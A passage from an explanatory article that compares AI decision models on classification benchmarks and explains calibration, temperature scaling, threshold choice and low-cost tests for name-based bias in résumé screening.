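Bennett's October comparison for Arize, like the index, covers several kinds of decision. Arize sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI agents, and customers can use Jev as a judge within that software. The company therefore benefits if decision models are useful, but it has no obvious interest in any particular one winning.

The eight models competed in three knockout rounds. In the first, they had to detect hallucinations in RAGTruth, a set of language models' answers in which people marked claims the source text didn't support. In the second, they evaluated language models' output with Phoenix, Arize's open-source tool. In the final, they chose tools and skills for an agent. The leading models were close in accuracy, so luck may have influenced which ones advanced. They differed more in speed, cost and sensitivity to wording. Most models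 reversed their answers when Bennett asked a question "the wrong way".

Bennett makes a case for Clef 27B, presumably the model that the index lists as Clef, but its results on the index were much less favourable. At launch, Clef passed 36% of the documents in AA-Paperclip, changed its answer on a third of the questions in AA-Symmetry and cost more per task than any other decision model. One possible reason for the difference is that AA-Paperclip requires 15 right answers in a row, while a hallucination check needs only one.

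Two smaller tests gave conflicting results. In *Jev has company*, aHev (2026) had decision models reorder the 30 documents that a keyword search found for each query. Each model was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting relevant documents near the top. *OpenAI makes four* (aHev, 2026) added OpenAI's model. aHev also offers services to businesses.

The other test comes from Saha and Husain, who sell a course on evaluating AI systems. They had six models look for errors in 100 logs of an apartment-leasing agent. They wanted at least 80% precision (the share of flagged logs that contain an error) and 80% recall (the share of faulty logs that the model flags). Some model versions differed slightly between the two tests.

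| Model | Reordering search results | Finding errors in an agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 0.501 | Met both minimums |
| Jev | 0.501 | Fell short |
| Clef-flash | 0.498 | Fell short |
| OpenAI's model | 0.472 | Met both minimums, with the best separation |

OpenAI's model came last in one test and first in the other. The second test used only 100 logs, so some of the differences in it may be luck, but in the first, OpenAI's model was clearly behind Jev on all three collections of documents. Neither test included the decision models that have led the index, such as Drex Max and Snap, so the results can't confirm or refute how the index ranks them.

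How a developer poses the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Clef-flash scored 0.498 when it judged one document per call, but 0.283 when it received all 30 at once, which was worse than keeping the keyword search's order. Decider did equally well whether aHev asked it to choose among the 30 documents or to judge each of them in one call, but the first method cost $0.40 per 1,000 queries and the second $11.59.

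How Jev compares with language models also varies. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to AI models, compared Jev with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 80 requests it wrote itself. Jev matched the expected category on 95% of the requests and Haiku on 74%.

An academic study found a much smaller difference between Jev and Haiku 4.5. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested Jev and 19 language models on 18 classification tasks, such as detecting misinformation or a speaker's political leaning. They used three tasks as a pilot and the other 15 for their main comparisons. By their figures, Jev did better than Haiku 4.5 on nine of those 15 and worse on six.

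On 14 of the 15 tasks, Jev scored lower than the best language model for that task, usually by about 12 points out of 100. It also cost a median of 44 times less. Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether five features of a task, including text length and the number of options, could explain the size of the gap, but none did so reliably. A buyer therefore can't easily tell from a task's description how well Jev will do on it.

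The index also leaves out small classifiers trained for a single task, which some buyers should consider. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, expects that Jev would not beat such a classifier on a narrow, well-defined problem. The social science study supports this. On nine of 17 tasks, classifiers that other researchers had trained for each task by 2023 did better than every model that Ibrahim and Zaki ran in 2026. Unlike a decision model, though, those classifiers needed labelled training data.

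### Jev on 1,232 banking messages

A buyer who has chosen a model still needs to know what its probabilities mean on the messages it will receive. Islam (2026) measured this for Jev in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. Islam is a data engineer at Verne, which does engineering work for clients. On 30 September she gave Jev 1,232 messages from Banking77, a public dataset, and asked which of 77 intents each one expressed. The run cost 9.4 cents.

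The row for confidence below 1.0 is calculated from Islam's other figures, and the 65% is the midpoint of its range. The rest of the table shows the results she reported.

| Answers | Share of all answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 1.0 | 41% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Confidence below 1.0 | 59% | about 80% | about 67% |
| Confidence of 0.6 to 0.7 | – | about 65% | 44% |
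| All | 100% | 88.1% | 79.5% |

Jev's confidence scores were mostly reliable for its most confident answers but too high for its middling ones. A company that expected 65 of every 100 answers in the 0.6 to 0.7 confidence range to be right would find that only 44 were.

Researchers often summarise such gaps as a calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Jev's calibration error was 0.086, which equals the overall gap between its confidence (88.1%) and its accuracy (79.5%). Jev was therefore overconfident, or at least not underconfident, in practically every group, because underconfidence in some groups would have made the overall gap smaller than the calibration error.

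An error of this kind would hardly affect a model's place on the index. The Decision Score falls by 50 times the average squared gap, so a gap of 13 percentage points on 59% of the answers lowers the score on one test by at least 50 × 0.59 × 0.13² ≈ 0.5 points. The actual loss is probably not much more than one point.

### Temperature scaling

Islam corrected much of the error with temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, the temperature T. It works as follows:

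1. Collect some examples with known answers and the model's probabilities for them.
2. For a trial value of T, raise every probability to the power 1/T, then divide each result by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Repeat this with other values of T, and keep the one that gives the right answers the highest probabilities overall. The usual measure is the average log loss.
4. Apply that T to new questions, and check the result on labelled examples that played no part in choosing it.

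The support ticket from the beginning had probabilities of 0.81 for Billing, 0.14 for Technical and 0.05 for Account. If T is 2, the power is ½, so we take the square roots, which are 0.90, 0.37 and 0.22. Dividing each by their total, 1.50, gives the middle column of this table.

| Team | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Technical | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
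| Account | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence, and one below 1 raises an underconfident model's confidence. The options stay in the same order, so the number of correct answers doesn't change.

Fitting a temperature on only 50 labelled messages reduced Jev's typical calibration error on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels barely helped further, reducing it to 0.058, because the temperature is a single number and can't correct every kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Some of the remaining error is also chance, since even a perfectly calibrated model shows small gaps on a limited number of messages.

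Temperature scaling suited Jev's errors here because it changes intermediate probabilities but leaves a probability of exactly 1 unchanged. It also leaves a probability of 0 unchanged, so it can't help when Jev gives the right answer a probability of 0. Jev did this on 6.2% of the messages, which is about 30% of all its mistakes. Software that falls back on Jev's second choice would get those messages wrong too.

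For routing, Islam recommends choosing the threshold from measured accuracy instead of assuming Jev's confidence is accurate. If the bank wanted 95% of the automatic answers to be right, it could handle 58% to 60% of the messages without a person.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

The correction that helped on banking messages would have made calibration worse on police reports. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had Jev answer questions about Texas crash reports, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep, and compared its answers with 2,416 human judgements. Islam reports that they found Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. The slope they measured, 1.63, corresponds to a temperature of about 0.6, whereas the banking messages needed one above 1. Recalibrating on human labels reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

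This is partly because users have different mixes of cases. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that two companies can define spam the same way but receive different amounts of it. Jev returns the same probability for the same message at both.

Suppose half of the first company's messages are spam, and Jev's score of 0.8 is accurate there. Out of 100 messages with that score, 80 are spam and 20 are not. The second company receives the same kinds of spam and ordinary mail, but only 10% of its messages are spam, so its ratio of spam to ordinary mail is a ninth of the first company's. For every 20 ordinary messages with a score of 0.8, it therefore receives about 9 spam messages with that score, instead of 80. The chance that such a message is spam is 9 in 29, or 31%, even though the model, the question and the score are the same.

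A developer could try telling Jev how common spam is, but it probably wouldn't use the information well. Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. In a test Islam describes, Jev predicted the same face of a fair die 400 times, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. Predicting a die roll is an odd use of a decision model, but in both cases anyone who understood the question could have worked out the right probability.

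Besides facing a different mix of cases, a model may misunderstand what a category means to the people who labelled the examples. In the social science study, the share of correct answers among those with a confidence of at least 0.9 varied widely.

| Task | Right, among Jev's confident answers |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 97.5% |
| Indian English dialect | 92.2% |
| Median task | 81.5% |
| Which Wikipedia editor has more power | 64.4% |
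| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 61.1% |
| Empathy in peer support | 38.3% |

On the empathy task, Jev gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9 and got most of those wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble on the dialect task, because models usually do badly on dialects, but Jev's calibration error there was 0.063, the lowest of all the models they compared. Even specialists did not predict where calibration would fail. The labels are also debatable, since trained annotators disagree about things like empathy, but any company whose own categories are vague would have the same problem.

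Rankings by calibration also differ between tests. Benchmark Heaven gave GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, 90 points for calibration and Jev 83. In the study by Ibrahim and Zaki, Luna at the same setting had the highest median calibration error of all the models, 0.333 compared with Jev's 0.157. The two tests may have obtained Luna's confidence in different ways, which could explain some of the reversal.

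Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another either. aHev could discard documents that Jev scored below 0.1. When OpenAI's model judged the documents, the same threshold left only 6% of one collection's candidates and removed a quarter of the relevant documents.

Jev's confidence was still higher for right answers than for wrong ones on most of the social science tasks, which is enough to make it useful for passing doubtful cases to a stronger model. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answers above 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and the combination cost 56% as much. With a cheaper second model, Gemma 4 31B, and a threshold of 0.5, the combination was slightly more accurate than Gemma alone, because the two models made different mistakes.

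### What does a test on your own data take?

The model calls cost almost nothing, but finding out which answers are right is expensive. paddo ran 9,081 uncertain product matches through Jev in 13 minutes for 32 cents, clearing a queue that human reviewers would never have finished.

Molas suggests using a few hundred labelled examples. They should come from recent work and include the awkward cases, since every model would do well on easy ones. The company can use half to fit a temperature and choose a threshold, and the other half to check both. If it tries several models, it should give each its own threshold. Saha gives the example of a model that scores every faulty log 0.4 and every sound one 0.1. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would miss every faulty log, but at 0.3 it would make no mistakes.

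A larger second half makes the check more precise. If 95% of 100 answers above the threshold are right, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the true figure could easily be 91%. With 400 such answers, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. The company also needs to repeat the test when its messages change or the supplier releases a new version of the model.

Jev reports its probabilities to two decimal places, as Rafe and Das note, so it can't give a rare event a chance of 1 in 1,000. It must return either 0 or at least 0.01, which is ten times too high.

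### A number without reasons

A model can pass all of these checks and still treat some people unfairly. Willison hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, and warns that its bare number could hide "all manner of unseen bias" that would be tricky to find by experiment.

A language model's written reasons may be unreliable, but they can still reveal bias. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2026, shows demographic differences in how language models explain and defend their decisions, even when the decisions look fair. A model that produces no text can't be checked this way.

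However, a probability can reveal a bias that a choice alone would hide. Two résumés that are identical except for the name might get scores of 0.92 and 0.74, while a language model's parsed answer might be "invite" for both.

The index doesn't measure fairness. AA-Paperclip includes résumés, but it scores models by whether their answers match the reference answers. A model that passed 70% of the documents from one group of applicants and 56% from another equally large group would get the same 63% as a model that passed 63% of each. If the reference answers to a question about suitability were biased, a model with the same bias would score higher than a fair one. AA-Symmetry changes the wording of a question, but none of its published examples change the person the question is about.

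Willison himself replies that thousands of experimental prompts cost only a few cents. The simplest experiment for hiring is to change only the name on a résumé. A company could test 1,000 résumés of about 1,000 tokens each, each under ten names that suggest different sexes and ethnic backgrounds. Those 10 million tokens would cost 42 cents at Jev's launch price.

The company should then compare both the average scores and the shares of applicants above its threshold. Suppose the threshold for an interview is 0.70 and one set of names lowers every score by 0.02. If 8% of the résumés would otherwise score between 0.70 and 0.72, even this small drop would make 8 applicants in 100 miss an interview because of the name alone.

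A tester who changes only names can find only one kind of bias. A school, an address or a gap in employment can also reveal an applicant's background, but changing these would change information that might be relevant to the job. To find these biases, the company has to compare the model's mistakes on real applicants, for example how often it rejects qualified people from each group.

To compare how often the model wrongly rejects qualified applicants from each group, the company needs experienced recruiters to decide who is qualified. If the model wrongly rejects 20% of one group and 25% of another, the company needs about 560 qualified applicants from each for the gap to reach two standard errors. At five minutes per résumé, judging those 1,120 people would take about 93 hours, and finding them among unqualified applicants would take longer. The recruiters may also share the bias that the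 test should detect. Cheap model calls therefore resolve Willison's objection for differences that a tester can create by editing a résumé, but only partly for other differences.
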